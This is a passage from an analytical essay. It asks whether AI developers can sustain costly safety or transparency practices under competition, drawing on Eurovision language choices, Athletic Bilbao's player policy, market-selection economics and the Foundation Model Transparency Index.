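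This distinction overlaps with the one between valuing something for itself and valuing it as a means, but the two are not the same. *Développement de la francophonie et concours de l'Eurovision* (Diard, 2018), a written question from a member of parliament to the French culture minister, calls the French-speaking world one of France's main instruments of soft power. For Diard, singing in French is a means to national influence, and it works without victory because the audience hears French wherever the song finishes. A win would spread the language further, so b is not zero for France either, but most of the benefit comes from taking part. A safety practice that a developer values as a means could be just as durable if it worked as directly.

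### Inferring values from choices

Nunes Amaral and colleagues instead infer what the four countries value from what they did. In the model, a broadcaster that keeps its own language has a reason worth more than V(p − q), but the reason need not be love of the language. The broadcaster may care little about winning, doubt that English helps, want to stand out, leave the choice to a domestic festival, or fear an argument at home.

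Italy may care less about winning than its three victories suggest. According to That Eurovision Site's *Sanremo 2026 rules released* (2025), Italy withdrew after the 1997 contest and did not return until 2011. A broadcaster that can stay away for so long presumably places a modest value on winning. Italy also missed the first 12 contests after the language rule ended for good in 1999, so its record of declining to sing in English is much shorter than the study's comparison of songs before and after 1999 implies.

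A country's spending on other things that help a song would show whether it wants to win. One that hires expensive stage designers and sought-after songwriters but won't sing in English wants to win and makes an exception for its language, while one that economises on everything may not care about the result. All four countries adopted the danceable style of their successful rivals, which suggests some interest in winning, though it may only reflect changing fashion.

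A broadcaster may also believe that its own language gives it as good a chance as English. France had some reason to believe this after 2021, when Barbara Pravi came second with "Voilà", according to Eurovisionworld's *Submissions open for Eurovision France*. A run of poor results should make a broadcaster reconsider French if it chose the language because it thought French could win, but not if it values French for other reasons. In the years before 2016, songs without English rarely reached the top three, and in 2016 France, Italy and Spain all used some English. They seem to have responded to results more than they would have if they simply valued culture over winning. Minutes of selection meetings would be better evidence, especially if they recorded where the broadcaster expected each candidate song to finish.

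The researchers have offered both cultural promotion and standing out as explanations. In the published paper they describe a preference for "cultural distinctiveness over competitive optimization", where "distinctiveness" could mean either. The Complexity Science Hub article attributes to them the idea that these countries use their cultural identity as a strategy for standing out. A company can also use an unusual practice to attract customers, as IBM may be doing by being open about its models.

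We should be able to tell the two apart by what broadcasters do when the attribute becomes common. By 2025 many other broadcasters had gone back to their own languages, so a song without English no longer attracted attention for that reason alone. France, Italy and Portugal still sang without English in 2026. This is only weak evidence against the idea that they wanted to stand out, because Italian and Portuguese are each still rare in the contest even when English is less common. A better test would be a year with several other songs in the same language, when a broadcaster looking for attention would have a reason to try something else.

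### Domestic selection

Italy makes much of its choice of language at the Sanremo festival, before anyone has to think about Eurovision. *Sanremo 2022* (2021), the Italian public broadcaster RAI's rulebook for that year's festival, requires lyrics in Italian but allows short phrases in dialect or a foreign language if the song keeps its Italian character. That Eurovision Site reports a similar rule for 2026, when the Italian public and juries of Italian journalists and radio professionals were to choose a winner who could then go to Eurovision in Vienna. If a song goes to Eurovision because it won a contest for Italian songs, its language is weak evidence of what Italy wants from Eurovision.

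The Sanremo festival does not fully settle which language Italy sings in at Eurovision. RAI's Eurovision clause for 2022 gives the place to the winning artist, without mentioning the song or its language. Sanremo allowed songs of up to four minutes that year and Eurovision allows three, so an artist may have to rework the song anyway and could translate some of it. In 2011 Raphael Gualazzi sang "Follia d'amore" in Italian at Sanremo, then took a partly English version, "Madness of Love", to Eurovision and finished second. Most Italian entrants since then have had the same option but made little use of it.

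Spain's rules are more revealing because the Spanish broadcaster, RTVE, created Benidorm Fest to choose its Eurovision entry, whereas Sanremo is a national institution that also supplies a Eurovision singer. Benidorm Fest's language rule is therefore a decision about Eurovision. The festival's rulebook, *Bases que regulan la selección de la canción y representante/s de España* (2025), calls for lyrics in Spanish or one of the country's co-official languages, such as Catalan or Basque, and limits other languages to 40% of the words. Ara's *The most irrelevant Benidorm Fest celebrates its final this Saturday* (2026) reports that RTVE went ahead with the festival in February 2026 although it had already withdrawn from that year's contest, so the domestic audience evidently matters to it as well.

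In 2018, the French channel France 2 similarly required songs in the national selection to be 70% in French, according to the ministry's reply to Diard. Eight of the 18 candidates included some English or Italian, usually in the chorus. The winner, "Mercy" by the duo Madame Monsieur, was entirely in French despite its title. The ministry was pleased and said France had sent Europe a clear signal of its attachment to cultural and linguistic diversity.

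One can test whether a selection rule causes the choice of language or only records it by identifying who can change the rule and watching what happens when they do. If RTVE dropped its limit and Spanish juries still chose songs in Spanish, the rule would have mattered less than the voters' taste. If the winners switched to English, the rule would have been preventing the switch, and the choice of Spanish would have reflected the values of whoever wrote the rule. The same test applies to a developer whose charter requires a safety practice. The charter is good evidence of what its founders wanted, but weaker evidence of what the managers who now have to follow it want.

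### The French dispute of 2008

People in France disagreed openly about the country's largely English entry of 2008. France 3, a public channel, had chosen "Divine" by the electronic musician Sébastien Tellier, which had only 13 words in French, according to ESCToday. AFP's *Fashion's Gaultier to turn Eurovision commentator* (2008) suggests that the channel wanted a more fashionable image for the contest. Marie-Claire Mézerette, its head of entertainment, said Tellier had tried to translate the song and found it impossible, ESCToday reports. His producer, Marc Teissier du Cros, argued that half the entrants were singing in English and that French was not the best way to be understood.

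Many politicians were furious. In *Eurovision*, a written question to the culture minister, Gonnot complained that France was giving up the defence of its language in front of hundreds of millions of viewers. A second member of parliament, Francina (2008), argued that the public broadcaster was formally obliged to promote French. *French Artists' English-Language Songs Top Charts* (Elash, 2008) reports that a third, Jacques Myard, called the entry unconstitutional. According to Exclaim!, Alain Joyandet, the junior minister for relations with French-speaking countries, said that anyone with the honour of representing France "sings in French".

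Tellier agreed to add some French words, but the song stayed mostly in English. The culture minister's reply to Gonnot appeared ten days after the final. She had told the managers of France 3 to keep the cultural and linguistic stakes in mind. She had also asked the EBU to require that each entrant's own language predominate in its song, a rule that would have applied to France's rivals too.

At a festival in Bourges in April 2008, Elash found that most of the French bands were singing in English, for the first time in the festival's history. One guitarist told her that he was no longer concerned with defending the language and wanted to communicate with everyone. It made little sense that year to speak of how much "France" valued French, because the channel put the artist and its own image first, several politicians put the language first, and the musicians disagreed with the politicians.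 French entries over a longer period partly reflect which of these groups had the most say.

The dispute also shows that a broadcaster that sings in French after such a row may be ignoring the example of successful foreign songs while conforming to expectations at home. In the model, backlash adds a penalty, c, for dropping the attribute. The broadcaster keeps French if w + c exceeds V(p − q), but observers cannot tell from its songs how much of the total is w and how much is c. They could tell more if politicians lost interest, because a broadcaster that had been avoiding criticism would then feel free to use English, while one that valued French would not.

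Developers face penalties of this kind too. Employees may resign if a company drops a safety practice, and customers or officials may complain. As with Deutsch and Gerard's partitions, one could separate fear of these penalties from conviction by looking at what a developer does where outsiders can't see. For example, few outsiders can check how carefully a company tests a model that only its own staff will use, though many read its public risk reports. If an inspector or a former employee later revealed that the company had tested such models as thoroughly as its public ones, it probably wasn't acting out of a wish for approval.

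## Whether an entrant that accepts a handicap survives

Portugal failed to reach the Eurovision final in eight of the 11 contests it entered from 2004, when the semi-finals began, to 2015. It stayed away in 2013 and 2016 but came back each time, and in 2017 it won with a song in Portuguese. A company with a similar run of failures would probably have run out of money before it succeeded. The argument's third premise is that an entrant can keep its valued attribute, despite the handicap, and stay in the competition. So this premise is easily met in Eurovision, but in a market it depends on how profitable the company is, who owns it and who will finance it.

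### Losing at Eurovision

A public broadcaster pays for its Eurovision entry from a budget that does not depend on how many points it wins, and it can enter again the year after finishing last. From 1994 to 2003, however, more countries wanted to take part than the programme had room for, so the EBU made those with the weakest results sit out a year. Portugal missed the 2000 contest this way and returned in 2001.

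From 2000 the EBU guaranteed France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom a place in the contest, and since the semi-finals began it has sent them straight to the final. Italy joined them when it came back in 2011. They get these places because of the money they contribute, not their results. An automatic place doesn't guarantee points, and Germany and the United Kingdom have both finished last several times. In 2026 France came 11th and Italy came fifth, both singing in their own languages. Portugal has kept its language without an automatic place, so a country can manage without one, though having one presumably makes it easier for a French producer to choose a song in French.

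Spain boycotted the 2026 contest over Israel's participation; nobody excluded it for singing in Spanish. *Eurovisión 2027 anuncia sus 36 países participantes* (Ruiz, 2026) reported in October that the EBU had confirmed 36 countries for the next contest and given Spain until December to decide whether to take part. Its participation was still undecided on 4 December, according to ESCplus España's *Ana María Bordas continuará presidiendo el Grupo de Referencia de Eurovisión* (2026). By leaving over one value, Spain also stopped singing in Spanish to the Eurovision audience.

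### Why markets might remove a divergent firm

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever they intended. Managers who face real uncertainty cannot calculate which strategy would earn the most. But firms try different strategies and only some firms last, so a market can look as if managers had calculated the most profitable strategy, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Uncertainty, Evolution and Economic Theory by Armen Alchian* explains.

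In 1953, Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that a business that does not behave as if it were maximising its returns will tend to lose resources and "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from the outside" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, 2002). Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

Alchian's version leaves more room for a divergent firm. The firm needs to make a profit, which it can do by outperforming its actual competitors, however badly they perform. Alchian compares this to a race, in which the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). A developer that spends heavily on safety can therefore survive among rivals that waste as much on something else, and its position becomes precarious only when a rival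 appears that wastes nothing.

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) considers employers who give up profit to act on a prejudice. Suppose two groups of workers are equally productive, but most employers avoid one group, so its wage falls to 90 while the other group earns 100. An employer without the prejudice can hire the cheaper workers and undercut its prejudiced competitors. If it can expand without raising its unit costs, it will eventually take the whole market, and the prejudiced employers must change their hiring or close.

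Competition would work the same way against an employer who paid more for an admirable reason, such as refusing to employ children. Becker also argued that employers interested only in profit will cater to their customers' prejudices, as Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) note in *The Morality of Markets*. An attribute, whether a prejudice or a safety practice, can therefore last indefinitely if customers pay for it rather than the employer.

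Becker's conclusion also requires that firms earn no more than they need to stay in business. A firm with a patent, a famous name or expertise that others lack earns a surplus, which economists call a rent. While the rent lasts, the owner can spend it on an attribute. This reduces the owner's income and might tempt them to sell the firm to somebody who would run it for profit, but the market does not force them to sell.

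### When less profitable firms survive

Blume and Easley's 2002 paper tests the selection hypothesis in a model where each firm has one owner, cannot borrow or sell shares, and grows only by reinvesting its earnings. Suppose two owners are equally patient, one firm consistently earns a higher return, and the less profitable firm does not become more efficient as it invests more. In this case, the less profitable firm's share of the market's capital shrinks towards zero, as Friedman predicted.

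The result changes if the owners differ in patience. Survival in the model depends on a firm's return multiplied by its owner's discount factor, a number below one that measures how much the owner values consumption next year relative to now. Suppose a divergent firm turns each unit it invests into 1.9, and its rival turns each unit into 2. If both owners have a discount factor of 0.9, the products are 1.71 and 1.8, and the rival wins. If the divergent firm's owner instead has a discount factor of 0.95, its product is 1.805, and the rival slowly disappears even though it is more profitable. The more patient owner takes less money out of the business, which makes up for the lower return.

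The market may never reach a stable state. As some firms grow and others shrink, prices change, and so does the relative profitability of different ways of running a firm. Blume and Easley give examples in which the market cycles indefinitely. A practice that is expensive for an entrant one year may therefore be less expensive a few years later, if the entrant survives that long.

In the second model, firms can raise money from investors. If all investors forecast profits correctly, none of them funds a less profitable firm, so it never opens. But if investors disagree, some may fund such a firm because they overestimate its profits, and they do not necessarily lose their money and disappear. In some examples their wealth grows, and they keep the firm alive by continuing to invest in it. Investors who knowingly accept a lower return are a different case, because they have made no mistake.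 By the logic of the first model, they will become poorer relative to other investors unless they save more.

A firm run purely for its shareholders may not be the most likely to survive. Blume and Easley's 2007 survey describes a result by Dutta and Radner about firms with uncertain earnings. Owners who want the largest expected dividends leave only a limited amount of cash in the firm, so a long enough series of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that keeps more cash than its shareholders would like has a better chance of surviving. A developer that wants to protect a divergent safety practice might therefore benefit from building up reserves in good times.

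### Competition and ethical conduct

Even a firm that survives may drop the practice that made it different. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, treats ethical conduct as something owners buy more of when they are richer. If competitors cut their costs by hiring children or bribing customs officials, prices fall, and an owner who refuses to do these things earns less and so is willing to pay less for a clear conscience. In the decision model of the previous section, w falls as rivals misbehave, although the owner's moral opinions have not changed.

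Two of Shleifer's examples concern organisations that need money from outside. During the technology bubble around 2000, many young companies, including Amazon, funded their operations by issuing shares. Companies that reported their earnings conservatively had to raise money on worse terms than those that exaggerated them, which threatened the survival of some. Universities turn to commercial research and sport because they compete for staff and students, and Shleifer thinks even those with large endowments can "at best delay" this change. He is more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, but this does not help a firm that fails before then.

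Dewatripont and Tirole reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their basic model, the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically firms behave. Each firm sets a price and an ethical standard, a. When competition becomes more intense, customers switch more readily, so a firm that raises its standard loses more sales if customers dislike the change. But competition also reduces the profit on each sale, so each lost sale matters less. The two effects cancel out, and the firm chooses the standard at which

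αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here W′(a) is the benefit to society, per unit sold, of raising the standard slightly, and α is the weight the firm gives to that benefit. The extra cost per unit is c′(a), and φ′(a) is the price cut that would keep customers as willing to buy as before, which is negative if they like the higher standard. If a stricter standard does 10 worth of good per unit and α is one half, the firm will adopt it when the extra cost and the price cut add up to less than 5, however many rivals it has.

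The result holds under three conditions:

- Everyone involved cares about the consequences of a trade in proportion to its size.
- Firms can change their prices freely.
- The cost of a higher standard rises in proportion to how much the firm sells.

The difference from Shleifer comes down to α, which he in effect lets fall with the owner's income and Dewatripont and Tirole hold fixed.

Frontier developers do not meet the last condition very well. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs about the same whether a thousand people or a billion use it, but the benefit grows with the number of users. A large developer therefore has more reason to test than a small one, and competition that divides the same customers among more developers could lower standards even if nobody's values changed.

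The second condition fails when a firm cannot cut its price without making a loss. An owner with high standards might be happy to sell below cost to take customers from a less scrupulous rival, but would need somebody to cover the losses. Dewatripont and Tirole model a market where firms face the same demand and costs and customers prefer the less ethical product. They show that if nobody covers losses, every firm's standard falls to that of the least ethical profit-seeking firm as competition becomes extremely intense. One such firm entering a market of non-profits is enough to cause this.

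Some evidence comes from a study of American hospitals by Arnould and colleagues, which Dewatripont and Tirole cite. It found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when paying and replacing their managers. Donors noticed the change and gave these hospitals less.

But the race to the bottom in this model removes only the effect of the owners' ethics. If employees accept lower pay to work for a more ethical firm, or investors accept a lower return, the firm's costs fall and it can afford a higher standard however intense the competition. Anthropic has warned investors that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave. If those employees would demand more money from a less careful company, they are helping to pay for Anthropic's safety practices.

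Customers can reward a firm for its standards only if they can observe them. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) changes one assumption in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, so that customers know the average standard in an industry but not any particular firm's. With n firms, φ′ in the equation above becomes φ′/n, while the firm's own values count as much as before. If customers like high standards and there are five firms, a firm that raises its own standard bears the full cost but gets only a fifth of the reward. More competition then does lower standards. If customers dislike high standards, more competition raises them, because each firm gets a smaller share of the reward for lowering its own.

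Most people who use an AI system cannot tell how carefully its developer tested it, so the altered model probably describes them better than the original, though large business customers can ask for more information. Baland and Ferroni mention fair trade labels as one remedy, and outside evaluations might serve the same purpose for AI if customers trusted the evaluators.

### How a small handicap adds up

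Suppose a developer's rivals double in size each year, while its safety practices limit its growth to 90% a year. After one year it is 95% as large as it would have been without those practices, and after five years it is about 77% (0.95⁵) as large. The table follows two firms that start with revenue of 100, and assumes that the cost of training a frontier model starts at 80 and doubles every year.

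| Years | Rival's revenue | Divergent firm's revenue | Relative size | Cost of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 80 |
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 160 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,303 | 81% | 1,280 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,476 | 77% | 2,560 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 61,311 | 60% | 81,920 |

After five years the divergent firm is nearly 25 times its original size, but it can no longer pay for a frontier model out of its revenue. The cost of the model has grown even faster, partly because of its rivals' growth. The shortfall is 84, about 3% of the firm's revenue, which an investor could easily cover. By the tenth year the shortfall is 20,609, a third of revenue, and investors would need a good reason to supply that much every year.

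The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a frontier model cost 50 at the start instead of 80, the firm could pay for one until the 14th year. If the cost grew by 80% a year instead of doubling, the firm could always pay, because its revenue would grow faster. A firm that did not need the most capable model could stay in business with a smaller one, though a developer that wants influence over the leading companies might consider this a defeat.

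A handicap does not have to compound. A developer that releases every model one month later than it could have might see its sales follow the same path as its rivals', one month behind. If the rivals' sales double each year, the developer's will be about 94% of theirs after one year and also after five. Similarly, if Anthropic turned away every customer that violated its policies, it would be about 6% smaller, but the gap would widen only if it also grew more slowly as a result. The loss compounds when the missing money would have paid for the next model, or when customers who leave do not come back.

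Real growth rates also vary much more than in the example. In a market where Anthropic's revenue can grow more than tenfold in a year, both the developer and outsiders may take some time to notice a handicap of ten percentage points, so it is difficult to say how much a safety practice slows growth.

### Athletic Club of Bilbao

Athletic Club faces a harder test than any Eurovision entrant, because it can lose its place by doing badly. It plays in Spain's top football division, which relegates the bottom three of its 20 teams each year. For more than a century it has restricted itself to players with ties to the Basque Country, a region of about three million people on both sides of the border with France, while its rivals recruit from the whole world.

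Only Athletic, Barcelona and Real Madrid played in every season of the top division from its foundation in 1929 to 2025. Athletic came fourth in 2024–25, a year after winning the Spanish cup. But it has narrowly avoided relegation more than once, including by a single point in 2007. It has won the league eight times, most recently in 1984.

Athletic's handicap was smaller when its rivals were restricted too. Spanish clubs could not sign foreign players for much of the 1960s and early 1970s, and some limits remained after that. In 1995 the European Court of Justice's Bosman ruling ended the quotas that football's governing bodies had imposed on players from other EU countries. Athletic was still free to choose its own players and kept its policy, while its rivals recruited more widely. It won all its league titles before the ruling. Likewise, the Eurovision countries that kept their own languages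 gave up little while the rules prevented most of their rivals from singing in English.

Several things seem to sustain the club. Its members own it and elect its president, so no investor can demand a return or sell it to someone who would drop the restriction. Spanish clubs sell their television rights jointly, and since 2015 the top division has shared half of its portion equally, which gives Athletic a large income that does not depend on winning. The region produces many good footballers, and the club trains many of them itself, so richer clubs have to pay Athletic to sign them. Chelsea paid €80 million for the goalkeeper Kepa Arrizabalaga in 2018. Athletic can spend such sums on only a few eligible players, so it saves some of what other clubs spend on transfers, though sellers know how few alternatives it has.

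The club has also loosened its definition, so a player born elsewhere can now qualify by training at a Basque club. This brings in more players while keeping what most supporters seem to care about. A developer might similarly preserve a safety practice by making it less of a handicap without abandoning its purpose, though outsiders may struggle to tell such a change from a retreat from the practice.

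Real Sociedad, in nearby San Sebastián, once had a similar policy and won the league with it in 1981 and 1982. It signed its first foreign player in decades in 1989, later took players from the rest of Spain too, and was relegated in 2007, the year Athletic narrowly avoided relegation. Two clubs are too few to tell whether the restriction helps or hurts, but Real Sociedad's relegation shows that dropping it did not guarantee safety. However, we talk about Athletic because it survived, and a club that kept such a rule and sank into the lower divisions would be much less famous.

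Athletic can also survive with a modest result. It needs to finish above three other clubs to stay in the league, and its supporters will still come to matches if it finishes tenth. The AI frontier has no fixed number of places, and a developer ranked tenth may not be at the frontier.

### Who pays for a frontier developer's safety practices

Friedman acknowledged that outside money could keep an unprofitable business alive but treated this as an exception. Among frontier developers it is normal, as Anthropic's operating loss and record share sale in 2026 illustrate. As in Blume and Easley's second model, such a company's survival depends on the particular investors who believe in it. They can fund a divergent developer through years of losses, but they can also refuse to buy its next issue of shares.

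Google and Meta are in a different position, because advertising brings them enormous profits. Either could pay for almost any safety practice without raising money from new investors. Whether they do depends on what the people who control them want.

Investors can attach conditions to their money. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI, whose managers also wanted the change, completed it in October. An investor could also require a developer to keep a safety practice, or to drop one.

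The reorganisation turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic already was. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others whom the company affects. Dewatripont and Tirole see this legal form as protecting managers who depart from maximising profit. It gives them a defence if shareholders sue, but it does not oblige them to keep any particular safety practice. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

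Both companies have added another layer of control. Under the design Anthropic set out in 2023 for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's cofounders now also hold special shares that limit what outside shareholders can do. After OpenAI's reorganisation, a non-profit foundation held about 26% of the business and had the right to appoint and remove the business's directors.

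Control over the board is less useful when the company depends on people the board does not control. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent, who had full legal authority over the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of computing power, and Altman returned within five days. Athletic's members have an advantage because their club, though it needs players and an income, does not need a new investor every year.

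Dependence on others for computing power may be harder to escape. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic's models and compete with it, also rent it computers. They could weaken a safety practice without objecting to it, by giving priority to customers who can pay more, since a developer that has grown more slowly than its rivals will often be outbid. Long contracts and several suppliers reduce this risk, but they commit the developer to large payments, which it needs enough revenue to cover.

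Public funding removes much of the pressure to sell. A publicly funded developer, such as the Swiss institutions behind the open model Apertus, can keep an unpopular attribute for as long as the government funding it approves, much as RTVE can keep holding a song contest in Spanish without going to Eurovision. No government has yet given such a developer anything close to what the leading companies spend, so public developers have kept their attributes without having to fund frontier models.

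## Developers that value transparency

The makers of Apertus publish nearly everything about how they built it, while most companies publish far less about their models. Transparency is useful for testing the argument because researchers have measured it. Since 2023, academics at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.) A company that discloses more than its rivals may help them catch up or give somebody grounds to sue it. If it discloses more anyway, it may value transparency as France values French, or it may have customers who pay for transparency.

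### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, came out in December 2025. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what went into the company's main model, such as the sources of its training data, the computing power and the cost. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, including how the company tested it for risks. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

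Companies earn points for disclosing information, whether or not it is flattering. A company that reports using a lot of water earns the same point as one that reports using little. A company can also earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. A high score therefore does not mean that a model is safe.

The researchers asked 23 companies for a report covering every indicator, and seven agreed. For six more, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two people then scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

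| Company | Main customers | Open weights | Wrote its own report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Yes | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | No | Yes | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Yes | Yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Both | No | No | 46 |
| Google | Both | No | Yes | 41 |
| Amazon | Businesses | No | Yes | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | No | Yes | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Both | Yes | No | 32 |
| Meta | Consumers | Yes | Yes | 31 |
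| Alibaba | Both | Yes | No | 26 |
| Mistral | Both | No | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | No | No | 14 |
| xAI | Both | No | No | 14 |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher scores, which are consistent with the paper's mean of 40.69.

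### Did companies become less transparent?

The mean fell by 17 points from 58 in 2024, mostly because the set of companies changed. The four newly scored companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, average less than 22. Five companies from 2024 dropped out, including that year's top scorer. The mean of the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points.

Even this smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged. They rewrote 36, added 55 and made several stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points, which might account for Google's fall of six. Anthropic, which fell by five, wrote its own report in 2024 but not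 in 2025.

Some companies did disclose less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a supplier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that came third overall, stopped publishing the size of its training data and the energy it had used. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and the score of Writer, an American company, rose from 56 to 72. The indicators had become stricter, so both companies almost certainly disclosed more. However, IBM's answers closely follow the format of the sample answers the researchers supplied, so it may also have become better at answering.

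The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026, and Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents it as current. It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which are now several generations old. New disclosure laws have also taken effect since then, so today's scores could be quite different.

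### Meta and Mistral

Meta scored highest in the first edition of the Index, with 54, and rose to 60 in the second. It fell to 31 in the third, the lowest score among the six companies that appear in all three editions. Its disclosures shrank in every part of the Index. For example, it published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. In 2024, an observer could reasonably have concluded that Meta valued transparency and would remain transparent.

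Meta's advertising profits could easily have paid for another technical report, so a lack of money does not explain why it stopped. Perhaps it had never valued transparency much and disclosed a lot only while it had little to lose by doing so. Or perhaps it valued transparency as much as before, but the gains from building a leading model had grown enough to outweigh it. Wan and colleagues connect reversals like Meta's to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

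The French company Mistral fell further, from 55 to 18. In 2024 the researchers scored Mistral 7B, a model with public weights. In 2025 they scored Medium 3, whose weights Mistral kept private, and Mistral earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what went into the model. Some of the fall may be because Mistral did not write its own report in 2025. Unlike Meta, Mistral also depends on investors, so its change is weaker evidence of what its managers wanted.

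A short record of openness is weak evidence that a developer values transparency. Meta and Mistral published a lot about their models for no more than a few years before cutting back, while France, Portugal and Spain have sung mostly in their own languages for decades.

### Priorities or customers?

Wan and colleagues argue that how transparent a company is depends mostly on how much priority it gives to transparency. They point to the wide range of scores. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Market conditions therefore neither prevented such disclosure nor required it.

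This shows that companies have a choice, but not why they choose as they do. They also sell to different customers. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, the two that sell mainly to consumers average about 23, and those that sell to both average 30. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's problems, so it has reason to ask where the training data came from, while someone who wants help with a birthday speech probably doesn't.

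The gap between these groups has other possible causes, but who wrote the reports explains only a small part of it. All four business-focused companies wrote their own, and a company can disclose things that outside researchers could never find. Yet among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, those four still average 68, and the other three average 36.

It matters more that the four companies volunteered. Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, declined to take part, as did Microsoft and Nvidia. One company that declined told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers. If the companies that declined are more secretive, the average of 68 overstates how transparent business-focused developers are in general.

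Companies also differ in how much they could lose by disclosing information. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, and Writer puts its own at $7 million to $8 million. A frontier developer would learn little from how either was built. The researchers note that the developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power are the most secretive about how much they used. Amazon sells to businesses but also tries to compete with the largest developers, and it scored 39, between Google and OpenAI. Its score is easier to explain by what it could lose through disclosure than by what its customers want.

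Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all scored between 31 and 46 for transparency. They differ a great deal in what they say about safety, so their similar scores suggest that a company's own priorities don't alone decide how transparent it is. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking very low but have no incentive to stand out. This resembles Bernheim's model of conformity, in which people with different preferences act alike to protect their status.

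The gap between business-focused companies and the others suggests that customers pay for some transparency, though the volunteers make the gap look larger than it is. Scores within the business-focused group range from 39 to 95, so priorities may matter too. But the clearest evidence of a company's priorities is what it gives up for them, which the Index does not measure.

### Is IBM a deliberate non-conformist?

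IBM certainly knows that the leading developers disclose less than it does, but there is no evidence that it does worse by disclosing more. It advertises its Granite models with the slogan "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust" and contrasts them with models trained on pirated data. IBM makes most of its money from software, consulting and hardware, and a well-documented model helps it sell these to cautious companies.

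If IBM's customers prefer a documented model, IBM would publish its data sources even if it didn't value transparency for its own sake. IBM is a little like an Italian singer at Sanremo, who sings in Italian because the audience in the hall wants it.

A few of IBM's disclosures go beyond what customers are likely to demand. It earned six points that no other company earned, including one for naming the sources of its licensed data. It also disclosed how much water training used and an organisational chart of the staff who build the model. However, once a company has a process for answering such questions, each extra answer takes little effort, and the last few points gave IBM the highest score in the Index's history, which is good publicity.

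IBM is therefore better described as serving a niche, at least until something tests its commitment to transparency. A publisher might sue over a data source that IBM had disclosed, or customers might leave for more capable models whose developers disclose nothing. If IBM kept disclosing as much after losing money in either way, it would have a much better claim to be a deliberate non-conformist.

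A niche of customers who value transparency may sustain it more reliably than a developer's own conviction. IBM's disclosures could outlast several changes of management, as long as its customers continue to care about them.

### Developers that publish the whole recipe

Some developers release a model's weights together with the training data and code, so that others can study how they made it and build their own version, but few companies do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's open source definition. The recipe must include enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

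Publishing weights alone is no longer unusual. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights in August 2026. A release now diverges from common practice when it also includes the data recipe.

Mozilla's chief technology officer praises the Swiss for releasing the weights, data and code of Apertus, so Mozilla's 16 releases presumably do not include it. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, the centre supported the work with a grant on its Alps supercomputer.

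The current version of Apertus appeared in October 2026, in two sizes with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers train only on openly available data and exclude material with restrictive licences. If a website opts out of having its pages collected, they also remove pages they collected earlier. These rules deprive Apertus of text that less scrupulous developers can use. The developers also publish the charter that guides the model's behaviour.

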